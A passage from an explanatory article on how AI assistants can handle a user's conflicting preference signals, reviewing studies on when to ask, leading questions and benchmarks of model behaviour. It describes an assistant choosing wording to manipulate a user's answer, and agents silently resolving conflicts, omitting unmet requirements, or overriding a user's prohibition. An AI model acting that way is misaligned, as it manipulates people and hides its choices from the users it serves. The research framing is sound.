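Most of that saving comes from weighing searching against asking for each task, not from coordinating the agents. Wang and colleagues also tested a policy that does this weighing but ignores the effect on other tasks, and their method beat it by only 1.1% on average. Coordination mattered more as the number of tasks grew, with an average saving of 12% at 48 tasks. For someone with three or four agents, deciding well between searching and asking matters much more than the order of the questions.

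In a smaller test, language models chose suppliers while a script played the person. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, the coordinated method reduced costs by an average of 11% compared with the uncoordinated policy. The test used only ten sets of tasks, and the result varied widely among them. The method saved nothing when searches were expensive but the person was always available.

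The model assumes that every answer is correct and that a successful search settles the matter. The second assumption is especially doubtful when preference signals conflict. If the assistant searches Alice's records to find out whether she cares more about time or money, it will find her old bookings, which are one of the conflicting signals. In the model's terms, the chance that a search succeeds is then close to zero, and only Alice can help. This makes it simpler to order the questions. Wang and colleagues show that if no search can succeed and the agents have no other work, it is optimal to answer the most urgent question first.

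### How often agents stop to ask

Alongside their timing experiment, Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions of simulated office work in which agents could ask questions at any point. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the work, and Claude 50%. The researchers consider this too late for questions about goals, but in their timing experiment on the same kind of task, learning the goal earlier didn't reliably help. GPT-5.2 asked questions in more of its sessions than Claude did but succeeded in fewer, 3% compared with 11%.

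Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers real use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. The experienced users also let it act without approval more often, so they seem to have moved from checking each step in advance to stepping in when something went wrong.

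| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | To take the next step themselves | 7% |
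| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude assigned these reasons itself, and Anthropic warns that it may have asked unnecessary questions or stopped at the wrong moments.

None of the categories isolates preference conflicts. About a third of the stops were for test results, credentials and other practical needs that have little to do with the user's preferences. A choice between approaches might reflect a conflict between the user's instructions and their earlier code, or the user might never have expressed a preference. Interruptions are just as ambiguous. If the 32% figure also holds for experienced users, they supplied missing context or corrections in about 3% of turns. Some of those turns may involve conflicts that Claude Code should have asked about, and others may involve ordinary programming mistakes.

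A developer also can't calculate a false-alarm rate from the counts. That would require recording whether each answer changed what the agent did, and asking users about a random sample of the decisions it made without consulting them.

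## Whether the person's answer settles the conflict

Suppose Alice replies that time matters more on this trip. Her assistant now has a third signal besides her original request and her bookings. This answer may not settle the conflict, because Alice can misread the question, reply in a hurry, or say what she thinks she ought to want. The assistant therefore needs a human model to interpret it, as it does for any other signal.

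### Evidence and decisions

Alice's answer has some advantages over older signals, such as her bookings for other trips. It is about this trip, and the assistant can show her the conflict before she replies, so her answer can take both signals into account.

However, Alice's answer may repeat an error in her earlier request. Suppose her request favors time, her bookings favor money, and each has an 80% chance of being right. The assistant then considers time and money equally likely to matter more to her. If she now answers "time", and this answer is independent and also 80% reliable, the assistant should be 80% sure that time matters more. But suppose there is a 50% chance that Alice just repeats her earlier request, and she otherwise answers independently. She will then say "time" with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if time matters more, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if money does.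 The assistant should then be only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% sure that time matters more.

Another argument for giving the answer special authority is that the decision is Alice's to make, whether or not her answer is accurate. She is the one travelling and paying, so she is entitled to pick a flight that the assistant expects her to regret. If she says "book the $9 flight", she has made a decision, and the assistant can act on it without working out *w*. It still doesn't know what she will want next month, so it should follow her decision now but treat her answer as one signal among several when it plans later trips.

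An answer settles only what the person was asked. If Alice says that time matters more, she hasn't chosen between the $6 and $9 flights, so the assistant still has to infer which one she wants. The assistant also shouldn't make an expensive booking because of a careless tap on a phone, though a confirmation screen with the price and duration would catch most such slips. It is harder to protect her from a leading question.

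### Showing people their contradictions

Economists have studied what people do when they see that their own preferences conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, about rules, called *axioms*, for choosing between lotteries. Under one axiom, removing an option you didn't pick shouldn't change your choice. Alice would break it if she picked the $6 flight from the full list but switched to the $2 flight once the $9 flight had sold out.

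For each rule, participants said whether they would rather have the rule determine their choices or choose for themselves, and their answer could affect their earnings. They accepted six standard rules about 85% of the time. They then made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had picked because people tend to break the rules on them. The computer showed them each contradiction next to the rule they had accepted, and they could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or do neither.

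The experiment also included the opposite of each standard rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". Some participants accepted these opposite rules too and saw their contradictions in the same format.

| What participants did about a contradiction | Standard rules (468 cases) | Opposite rules (124 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
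| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the contradiction in place | 37% | 33% |
| Something else | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes that people corrected once they noticed them, but claim only that breaking these rules *can* be a mistake. The rate varied widely between rules. Participants changed their choices in 79% of cases when they had chosen differently between the same two lotteries, but in only 29% when they had picked a lottery that was worse at every level of winnings. The rules with low rates all involved combining or comparing probabilities, so people may have disagreed with them or not understood the explanation.

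In 37% of cases, people reviewed two incompatible preferences of their own and kept both. For an assistant, this matters as much as the 47%. Tiredness may be part of the reason people kept both. Participants left 31% of contradictions in place the first time they could revise under a given rule and 40% the last time, though that difference could be chance. In another version, where rejecting a rule cost $1 and people therefore had more contradictions to review, the figure rose from 33% to 65%. If an assistant asks Alice to resolve ten conflicts in a row, it shouldn't expect her tenth answer to be much help.

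Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, showed people contradictions in their own choices without stating any rule. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and presented the same choices in several formats. For example, one screen showed a gamble in two stages, and another showed the same gamble with the probabilities multiplied out. If a student chose differently on the two screens, the program displayed both and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. It also asked students to rank options if they had chosen in a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the procedure.

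These 237 students revised 46.0% of their contradictory pairs towards consistency. They contradicted themselves in 22.4% of possible cases at the start of the first session and 8.4% by the end of the second, while the share of possible circular choices fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that most of the original contradictions were mistakes. The one exception was that students often invested differently after turning down a safe option than when they had never had it, and this was as common at the end (14.2%) as at the start (13.9%). Some people may really want to take a rejected option into account.

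The improvement partly wore off between sessions. The average number of circular patterns per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 in the first session, but was back up to 0.8 when the students returned. Most students faced different sums of money the second time, so they weren't necessarily reversing their earlier answers. But resolving contradictions in the first session did little to prevent new ones in the second. Even if Alice settles today's conflict, her assistant should expect her signals to conflict again on later trips.

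The students' explanations also leave room for doubt. When asked why they had revised a choice, they said in 45.7% of cases that they had made a mistake. In another 38.4%, they picked "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues count both explanations as support for consistency, because thinking about the questions may have helped people understand what they wanted. But taken literally, the second explanation means the questions changed the preference they were supposed to measure.

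### Do people revise to please the experimenter?

When a researcher points out a contradiction, participants may feel they are supposed to remove it. The opposite rules in the lottery experiment test this, because any pressure to follow rules should apply to them too. Participants accepted the opposite rules only about 10% of the time. When they resolved a contradiction, they sided with the rule in 79% of cases for standard rules and 36% for opposite rules, so pressure can't explain the whole effect. The 36% is still uncomfortably high for rules that make no sense, although the people who accept such rules may be unusually confused.

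An online version gave a much weaker result. Nielsen and Rehbeck recruited 500 people and tested only their most complicated rule, that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases and dropped the rule in 24%. For the opposite rule, the figures were 31% and 22%, so people were just as willing to change their choices to fit a bad rule as a good one. The researchers attributed this to noisier, less attentive answers. Someone replying to an AI assistant between meetings is probably more like these participants than like students in a laboratory.

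In a different check by Benjamin and colleagues, about half of the revision screens showed pairs of choices that already agreed, and students changed those only 1.9% of the time. This shows that people don't change their choices just because they have the chance. It doesn't rule out that being told they have contradicted themselves influences them, because the screens for matching choices mentioned no contradiction. The students rarely said they had chosen what they thought the researchers wanted, and they gave this reason more often for keeping a contradiction (3%) than for removing one (1%). But people under this kind of pressure may not notice or admit it.

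Comparing the two sessions gives better evidence. Students' first choices matched across sessions 68.1% of the time, and their final choices matched 72.2% of the time. If students had removed contradictions in an arbitrary direction, their final choices should have matched no more often than their first choices. The increase suggests that revision moved students slightly towards something stable.

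*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, by Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), casts more doubt on the idea that contradictions are mostly mistakes. They repeated the design of Nielsen and Rehbeck with several changes. They dropped the opposite rules, which may have made the standard ones look good by comparison. They called the rules "choice assistants", and let people review all their choices under a rule together, including those that didn't conflict with it. They also displayed the lotteries in a way that revealed why someone might want to break a rule. In this example, each column shows what the two lotteries pay in one possible outcome:

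| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only 38%. By the standard rule, everyone should pick the first. Yet if the last column comes up, anyone who picked the first gets nothing and knows they could have had €30. A person who hates that kind of regret has a reason to choose the second.

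Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person changed their choices to fit the rule and ended up endorsing it, and as intentional if they kept their choices and ended up rejecting it. By this measure, nearly 70% of the clear cases were intentional. In the earlier experiment, the same measure gives 47% mistakes and 13% intentional violations, so only about 22% of the clear cases were intentional. The comparison is rough because the earlier experiment offered revisions only to people who had already accepted the rule, and the later one used lotteries chosen to make regret tempting.

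People correct some of their choices when they see a contradiction. But the share that turn out to be "mistakes" depends on whether the question shows only the contradiction or also the reasons someone might have for it, so a designer can't look up a fixed rate. If an assistant tells Alice that her bookings contradict her request, without mentioning that the cheap flights saved her money, it encourages her to revise.

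### Can people say which signal to trust?

The assistant could ask Alice a more general question, such as whether it should go by what she says or by what she books. One good answer would settle many conflicts, but the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang suggests that people find this question hard. Participants made 13 choices and wrote instructions, then decided whether the choices or the instructions should guide an AI agent acting for them. Their bonus could depend on the result.

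The agent given the choices predicted later choices better for 46% of participants, the agent given the instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Excluding ties, 56% of participants had picked the better agent, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. If they had all picked the agent given their choices, about 62% would have been right.

About 82% of participants picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was mainly with their expectations. Those who picked the agent that was given their instructions believed on average that it was more accurate, but it was less accurate. Those who picked the other agent were right on average that it was more accurate, but they greatly overestimated its lead.

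This counts against asking people which signal to trust, but the 56% looks worse than it is. The two agents disagreed on only about three of the 13 later choices per person, so luck often decided which did better. If the agent given the choices was right in 14 of every 25 disagreements for everyone, someone who knew this would still pick the eventual winner only about 60% of the time. Fewer than 200 participants were left after removing ties, so the true figure behind the 56% could plausibly be from 49% to 63%. Nobody had seen either agent at work before deciding, and Alice might do better after watching her assistant for a few months.

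The experiment also measures accuracy against people's later choices. If some of those choices are mistakes that people would correct, an agent gains points for repeating them. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that it may be unclear what people truly prefer in areas where their statements and choices differ, for example because they act on impulse.

Their other results suggest a better kind of question. An agent that knew nothing about a participant was right 65% of the time, compared with 71% for an agent given the participant's instructions and 74% for one given all 13 choices. Two choices were enough to match the instructions, unless they were easy ones where one lottery was clearly better, which brought the agent only to 68%. So asking Alice to pick between two well-chosen flights may teach the assistant as much as asking her to describe what she wants.

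One problem is that people's descriptions of their preferences leave things out. The descriptions Claude wrote from participants' choices were over six times as long as the participants' own, and an agent that used them was right 73% of the time. The advantage of choices over instructions was also largest for people whose choices departed most from standard economic theory, perhaps because complicated preferences are harder to put into words. An assistant could therefore draft a description of Alice's preferences from her bookings and ask her to correct it. Nobody in this experiment corrected a draft, so it's unclear how well that would work, and descriptions written by GPT-5.4 didn't improve the agent's accuracy (71%). If the bookings are one of the conflicting signals, a draft based on them also favours that signal before Alice has said anything.

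### What to ask about

There are at least four things the assistant could ask Alice about:

| Subject | Example | What it can settle | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome | "Which of these flights would you like?" | This booking | Reveals little about later trips |
| The circumstances | "What is this trip for?" | A conflict that comes from mixing different situations | No help if the situations really are alike |
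| The reliability of a signal | "Should I go by your requests or your past bookings?" | Many conflicts at once | People often don't know |
| Higher-order preferences | "When you're tempted by an upgrade, do you want me to stop you?" | Which of two competing preferences to follow | Abstract, and the answer may depend on when the assistant asks |

An assistant can often ask about the circumstances behind a signal instead of asking how reliable the signal is. Alice may not know whether her bookings are a good guide to her preferences, but she knows whether she had to use her employer's budget site. The assistant can use her answer to work out how much weight to give the bookings.

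*Higher-order preferences* are preferences about which preferences to have or act on. Sometimes they are the only evidence that can settle a conflict, because the assistant's action determines what the person will want afterwards. Many such cases are harmless. For example, if the assistant hands someone a left shoe, they will then want the right one, but they wanted a pair all along.

In a harder case, Alice asks the assistant to arrange six months of work abroad, in Lisbon or Oslo, and she would then want to settle in whichever city she had worked in. Let her satisfaction be 10 if she goes to Lisbon and 2μ if she goes to Oslo, where μ sets the scale for comparing the two. The assistant should pick Lisbon if μ is below 5 and Oslo if it is above 5. But rescaling a reward function doesn't change behaviour, so nothing Alice could do in either city would reveal μ. If the assistant assumes a value,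 it may steer her towards whichever future preference is easiest to satisfy.

The assistant has to ask which of these lives she would rather have, but it can influence her answer. If it has spent the previous month showing her photographs of Lisbon, it has shaped the preference that was supposed to settle the conflict, and she might need to say whether she is happy with that too. The assistant could also have influenced that second answer, and the same problem would arise with every further question. In practice, the most the assistant can do is ask early, before it has done anything that favours one answer.

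People's answers about general principles are also limited predictors of their choices. In the lottery experiment, people who had accepted a rule later broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't accepted it. Yet when participants resolved a contradiction, they usually stood by the rule. If Alice tells her assistant to block upgrades, the assistant shouldn't expect her to stop wanting them, but the instruction may still reflect the preference she would stand by.

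### When the person doesn't know yet

All of these questions can fail if the assistant assumes that Alice already has the full answer and only needs to report it. Suppose she says she wants to save money, the assistant asks whether she's sure, and she says yes. The second reply tells it almost nothing new. People usually have clear preferences about familiar situations, and when Alice says "save money" she may be picturing a cheap flight that is also safe, arrives on time and leaves her fit for work. An assistant that takes her words at face value could book a flight that lands after her interview has started.

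The system would do better to describe cases in which a flight has some of the things she associates with a cheap flight but not others. It could ask whether she would still want the flight if it arrived at 3 a.m., or if it saved her $50 but she had to sleep in the airport. These questions help her work out an answer she may not have had before. They also take more of her time, so they make sense for a decision like moving abroad but rarely for choosing an aisle seat.

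*Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), describes a way to find the gaps in what a person has shown a system. Their robot learns to carry a coffee cup across a table from people's demonstrations. It checks how much each relevant feature varies between demonstrations. If the cup is always upright, the person evidently cares about keeping it upright. If the distance to a laptop varies widely, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. The robot says it is unsure how to handle that distance and asks for more demonstrations with the laptop in mind.

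Merker and colleagues study features that demonstrations leave underspecified, not signals that conflict. They tested 12 people with a real robot arm and told them in advance what the robot should do about each feature, so the participants had no preference to work out. The robot always named the correct feature. Naming it improved the learned reward function by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while asking for more demonstrations without an explanation made it worse by 0.018. Showing people what the robot would currently do and leaving them to spot the problem made it worse by 0.016. The explanations didn't make the task feel like less work, and only five of the 12 participants liked them best.

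Most of the benefit seems to have come from how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations. After naming the laptop, it weighted them heavily as evidence about the laptop and lightly as evidence about everything else. When the researchers removed this weighting, the same demonstrations made the reward function worse by 0.017. When they applied it to all three ways of asking, the three no longer differed significantly.

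After the robot named one feature, the participants also let the others vary more. Similarly, if an assistant asks Alice about price and time, and she picks a flight with a tight connection, it shouldn't conclude that she doesn't mind tight connections. An assistant should therefore store each answer together with the question that produced it.

### How wording steers the answer

Suppose a neutral question gets the right answer from Alice 85% of the time, whichever of time and money matters more to her. A question that leans towards money gets the answer "money" 95% of the time if money matters more, but also 60% of the time if time does. If the assistant starts out undecided, the answers should leave it this confident in them:

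| Question | After "money" | After "time" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 85% | 85% |
| Leaning towards money | 61% | 89% |

When a leading question favors one answer, the opposite answer is good evidence, because few people give it by accident. But more than three-quarters of the answers go with the wording, and those are weak evidence. For the original four flights, the leading question is worth 0.43 and the neutral one 0.79. The assistant can correct for the wording only if it knows how strong the effect is. If it ignores the effect, it will be 85% sure when it should be 61% sure.

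A more serious problem arises if the system chooses its own wording. Suppose Alice says "money" when the question leads her toward that answer and "time" when it doesn't. Her answers perfectly fit a preference for cheap flights when the assistant has asked a leading question and fast flights when it hasn't. If cheap seats are easier to find, an assistant that aims to satisfy this preference has a reason to ask the leading question, and it could then count manipulating her as a success.

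Telling the system to disregard its own actions doesn't solve this. Once it has sent the question, the message is part of the world, and a preference can depend on it just as a preference for an umbrella depends on rain. Alice's behaviour can't rule out such a preference either, so the designers have to supply a model of Alice in which wording affects what she says but not what she wants. They can also take the choice of wording away from the system. For example, the robot that asked about the laptop used a fixed template, so it couldn't phrase the question to its own advantage.

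Here is a leading question for Alice:

> You said you wanted the shortest flight, but you always book the cheapest. Shall I save you $8 and book the $1 flight as usual?

The question could steer her answer even if every fact in it is true. The word "but" suggests that she has made an error. Benjamin and colleagues used "but" when they showed students their contradictions, and they now recommend "and" instead. The question also mentions the $8 she would save and leaves out the eight extra hours. It offers only one of the four flights, and "as usual" makes any other choice sound like a departure from the norm.

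A more neutral version would be:

> Which flight would you like for this trip: $1 and 9 hours, $2 and 5 hours, $6 and 2 hours, or $9 and 1 hour? You can also say that you don't mind, or that something else matters more.

It gives the price and duration of every flight and doesn't force Alice to invent a preference. It isn't perfectly neutral, because it puts the cheapest flight first and draws attention to price and time over comfort. The assistant can vary the order from trip to trip, but it can't mention everything.

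Showing people both descriptions of a choice doesn't remove the influence of wording either. Benjamin and colleagues describe two older studies in which people saw a risky choice described in terms of lives saved, lives lost, or both. When people saw both descriptions, the share who took the risk fell between the shares for each description alone. That middle figure may be a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't necessarily reflect what people really want.

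The neutral question also leaves out Alice's earlier signals. If she saw them, she could notice a mistake, but she might also feel that she had to be consistent. Researchers face the same trade-off, because the more clearly they explain a contradiction, the more pressure they put on people to remove it. For a single booking, the assistant can avoid the problem by asking only about the flights. If it also wants to know how to handle later trips, it has to mention the conflict:

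> You asked for the shortest flight this time, but you booked the cheapest on your last six trips. Do you want something different on this trip? If not, which is closer to what you want, the shortest flight or the cheapest?

This wording lets Alice keep both preferences. If she says that the trips are different, the assistant can ask what makes them different.

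## What current language models do when a user's signals conflict

Suppose a language model runs Alice's assistant, which keeps notes on her past bookings. She asks for the shortest flight, but her past bookings point to a different one. To handle the conflict well, the assistant has to keep both signals in memory, notice that they conflict, judge whether the difference matters for this booking, and ask a question that would settle it. A failure at any of these steps can look the same to Alice, who sees a booked flight and no question. If each step went right 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would go right about 41% of the time.

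### Keeping both signals in memory

*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TANGLE, a benchmark of 541 test cases about 40 invented people. Each case gives a model 8 to 11 memories about a person, six distracting memories on related topics, and an ordinary request that leaves out the detail needed to resolve the conflict in the memories.

| Kind of conflict | Cases | Example | Missing detail |
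|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences that depend on context | 193 | A firefighter drinks only when he is off duty the next day | Whether he works tomorrow |
| Habits that keep reversing | 121 | A retired man logs every expense for a few weeks, gives up, and later starts again | What makes him give up |
| Sources that disagree | 227 | Two bank employees call an account a business account, but a printed summary calls it personal | How the bank classifies it now |

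The cases in the last row mostly concern facts, such as custody terms and delivery dates. The other 314 are closer to preference conflicts and match causes discussed earlier: different contexts, and preferences that change or compete.

In one version of the test, the models received the memories directly. In the other, Yang and colleagues turned the memories into simulated conversations, about 65 per person, and used four memory systems to extract and store information from them. The stored information included the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases with Letta, 69.1% with Mem0, 47.0% with A-mem and 46.2% with MemOS.

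The systems often kept relevant facts but lost the connection between them. In one case, a man tried a shared exercise app and then a log on the fridge before deciding to walk alone without tracking anything. At least one system kept only the final preference. An assistant using that record could give sensible advice without detecting that his habits keep changing.

When a memory system kept all the conflicting signals, the models noticed and explained the conflict about equally well, whichever system it was. The large differences between systems therefore come from what they store, and a better rule for asking questions can't make up for a signal the assistant no longer has.

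### From noticing to asking

Yang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored each reply from 0 to 4 on five qualities. Even when given all the memories, the best model averaged less than 15 out of 20.

The table shows four of the five qualities, averaged over the five models, for a balanced subset of 60 cases. (The fifth is whether the reply stays faithful to the memories.)

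| Quality (0–4) | Scored by GPT-5.4 | Scored by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the conflict | 3.27 | 3.02 |
| Explaining why it exists | 2.73 | 2.27 |
| Matching confidence to the evidence | 2.02 | 2.05 |
| Asking for the missing information | 1.54 | 1.69 |

A noticing score of 3 means the reply describes the specific conflict. An asking score of 1 means the question misses the point, and a 2 means it covers only part of what is missing. So the models usually described the conflict without being told to look for one, but seldom asked the question that would resolve it. All five models scored lowest on asking. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o scored worst on it, while Claude Sonnet 5 had the most even scores.

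When Yang and colleagues removed all six distracting memories, GPT-5.4's average score for asking rose only from 1.54 to 1.74, so too much irrelevant information doesn't explain the low score.

The models scored lowest on reversing habits, with an average total of 10.8 or 10.1 depending on the judge, compared with about 15 for preferences that depend on context. They recounted these histories accurately but didn't draw the obvious conclusion. A model might mention that the retired man had given up detailed budgeting after three weeks, then two weeks, then ten days, and still advise him to log every purchase. Scores for asking averaged below 0.7 in these cases, so many replies must have contained no question.

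A reply can be good despite a low score for asking, though. The firefighter wanted general advice on drinking during and outside the fire season. A reply could tell him to check the next day's roster, abstain if he is working, and drink moderately if he is off. That would answer him completely, so asking about tomorrow would add little. But a reply with no question scores 0 out of 4 for asking, however good the advice. TANGLE also contains no cases without a conflict, so it can't be used to measure how often a model would ask needlessly.

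The scores are somewhat uncertain. Two people who applied the same scoring rules gave identical scores 59.1% of the time and were within one point 85.8% of the time. People can therefore apply the rules fairly consistently, but these figures don't show that the two judging models agree with people. In one case about learning the piano, GPT-5.4 gave a reply 11 out of 20 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave it 7. The scores differed mainly over whether the reply had explained why earlier practice routines failed and asked about the cause.

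Yang and colleagues also tried separating the decision from the reply. The model first records what is uncertain and picks one of six actions: commit to an answer, give conditional advice, ask, verify, defer, or suggest a reversible trial. It then writes a reply that carries out the action. The researchers told the model to pick the least cautious action that the evidence justified, and to be more careful when a mistake would do more harm.

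The extra step made the confidence of all three models tested (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o) better matched to the evidence. GPT-4o also asked better questions. Gemini improved less, and its replies covered less of what mattered to the decision. Gemini still committed to one answer in 37% of the cases about reversing habits, whereas Claude suggested a reversible trial in 68% of them. Since the memories were the same with and without the extra step, at least some of the original weakness came from how the models decided what to do.

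### Contradictory instructions

An older benchmark, *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tests whether models can detect conflicting requirements and whether their responses point them out to the user. The researchers took 100 detailed writing instructions and added requirements that contradicted existing ones. For example, one instruction requires an email of exactly five sentences and later at least ten. They asked each model directly whether an instruction contained a conflict, then, in a separate test, gave it the instruction to carry out.

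For the first test, they report F1 scores, which combine missed conflicts and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{conflicts found}}{2 \times \text{conflicts found} + \text{false alarms} + \text{conflicts missed}}$$

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average (91.5%), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (87.3%). Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 67.1%. A program that always answers "yes" would do almost as well, scoring 66.7% when half the instructions contain a conflict.

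The test for every type of conflict includes the same 100 conflict-free instructions, so each model's errors can be calculated from its scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 88.5% on five of the nine types. A model that found 100 conflicts and raised 26 false alarms would get that score (200/226), and its scores on the other four types are consistent with the same 26 false alarms. The first two columns of figures below come from this calculation.

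| Model | Conflicts found when asked | False alarms when asked | Conflict mentioned without prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 14% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 9% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 26% | 45% |

The last column covers instructions with one conflict, except that Claude Sonnet 4.5's figure also includes instructions with two. The 45% combines the 36% of cases in which the model asked the user to clarify and the 9% in which it resolved the conflict itself and said so. In nearly all other cases, the models wrote the email or story, met only some of the requirements, and didn't tell the user which.

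He and colleagues then added a prompt that told four of the models to look for conflicts and ask about any they found:

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, before | Asked about a real conflict, after | Asked when there was no conflict, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |

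Without the prompt to ask about conflicts, none of the four models asked needlessly. With it, GPT-4o's false-alarm rate was 40%, compared with 13% when it only had to say whether a conflict existed. If Alice's assistant made 200 decisions a year, 10 of them with a material conflict, GPT-4o's rates would produce about 86 questions, 76 of them needless. The true number would probably be lower, because the test instructions average about 140 words and contain far more requirements than a typical request. But a general instruction to ask about conflicts seems a poor substitute for weighing how useful an answer would be.

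All four models with guiding-prompt results date from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from September 2025. The figures don't show how newer models would respond to the same prompt.

He et al. think the best response to a contradiction is to ask the user about it. That is debatable for a short email, because a model could instead write five sentences, mention that the user had also asked for at least ten, and offer to expand the draft. The user would get something useful at once and could correct it with one reply. Writing the email without mentioning the contradiction is harder to defend, because a brief note takes the user only seconds to read.

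### Why contradictory instructions are a special case

*ConInstruct* covers only conflicts between requirements that the user states in the same message, and the annotators rewrote any contradiction that was open to interpretation. Alice's request for the shortest flight conflicts with the record that she booked a $1 flight only under a human model that treats her bookings as a sign of what she wants. A language model could detect every contradiction in *ConInstruct* and still miss this conflict.

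There is much less evidence on conflicts between what users say and what they choose. When the two led to different predictions in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the written instructions in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. The models had to predict a choice and couldn't ask the person, so the results show which signal they favoured but not whether they would have asked if they could.

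The benchmarks also don't test the third ability, judging whether a conflict matters. In *ConInstruct*, no reply can satisfy both requirements, so every conflict matters. The conflict-free instructions test whether a model detects conflicts that don't exist, not whether it asks about real ones that make no difference. A better test would pair each conflict with a version where one option is best on either reading, like the fifth flight at $1.50 and 1.5 hours, and check that the model asks about the original conflict but books the flight without asking in the second version.

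### Agents that act without comment

Newer studies look at agents that call tools and change files, where a silent choice can have larger effects. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families tasks with incompatible instructions, such as different names for the same data field. The instructions came from up to five sources, including the operator's policy, the user and a saved memory note. The study covers almost 1.9 million replies. When two sources conflicted and the model followed one of them, at most 2.92% of its replies mentioned the conflict or hedged.

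Laddha and colleagues calculated that figure only from replies that followed one of the instructions, so it excludes any reply in which the model stopped to ask a question. This could matter for the gpt-oss models. gpt-oss-120b followed the operator's instruction in 75.73% of the replies that followed either instruction but in only 51.03% of all its usable replies, which implies that about a third of its usable replies followed neither. Some of those may have been questions. The researchers also searched for fixed keywords, which could miss a conflict described in other words.

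*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) measured how often models ask the user about a conflict. In each of its 52 scenarios, a user's saved preference conflicts with a skill file, a set of procedures that a developer has written for the agent. For example, the user might have said never to migrate a database without approval, while the skill file requires an immediate migration. Across 1,383 runs, three open-weight models stopped to ask in 5.9%, mentioned the conflict without asking in 5.1%, and did not disclose it in 89.0%. When they resolved the conflict by calling a tool, 98.8% of the calls came with no text.

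Nearly all the questions came from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, so an average across models is misleading. It stopped to ask in 20% of runs with the usual order of instructions and 24% with the order reversed, while the two Llama models almost never did. Pandey used keywords to classify the replies and describes the resulting figures for silence as lower bounds. They seem more likely to be upper bounds, because keywords that miss a paraphrased warning would make the models look more silent than they were.

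When a model doesn't ask the user which signal to follow, its choice often depends on details unrelated to the user's wishes. In the closest test to Alice's situation, Laddha and colleagues gave models a line from the user that conflicted with a saved memory note. When both were in one message, the models followed whichever came first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the two were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. In another study, He and colleagues found the opposite pattern within a single message, with later requirements more likely to prevail. The models and tasks differ too much between the studies to say why, but it isn't safe to assume that an assistant handling Alice's request will favor either the first signal or the last.

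A rule for settling conflicts can also have unwanted effects. Pandey told the models that skill files must take absolute precedence over saved preferences. GPT-OSS-20B then respected a user's prohibition on an action in only 10% of the relevant runs, down from 72%, although the rule didn't mention safety or permissions. The share of all its runs in which it stopped to ask also fell, to 7%. A developer who adds such a rule to settle minor formatting conflicts could remove a safeguard that the user deliberately set.

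Many of the conflicts in these two studies are between a user and a developer or operator, like the one between Alice and her employer. Asking the user may not settle these conflicts, but users can't object to a decision they don't know about.

### What developers ask of their models

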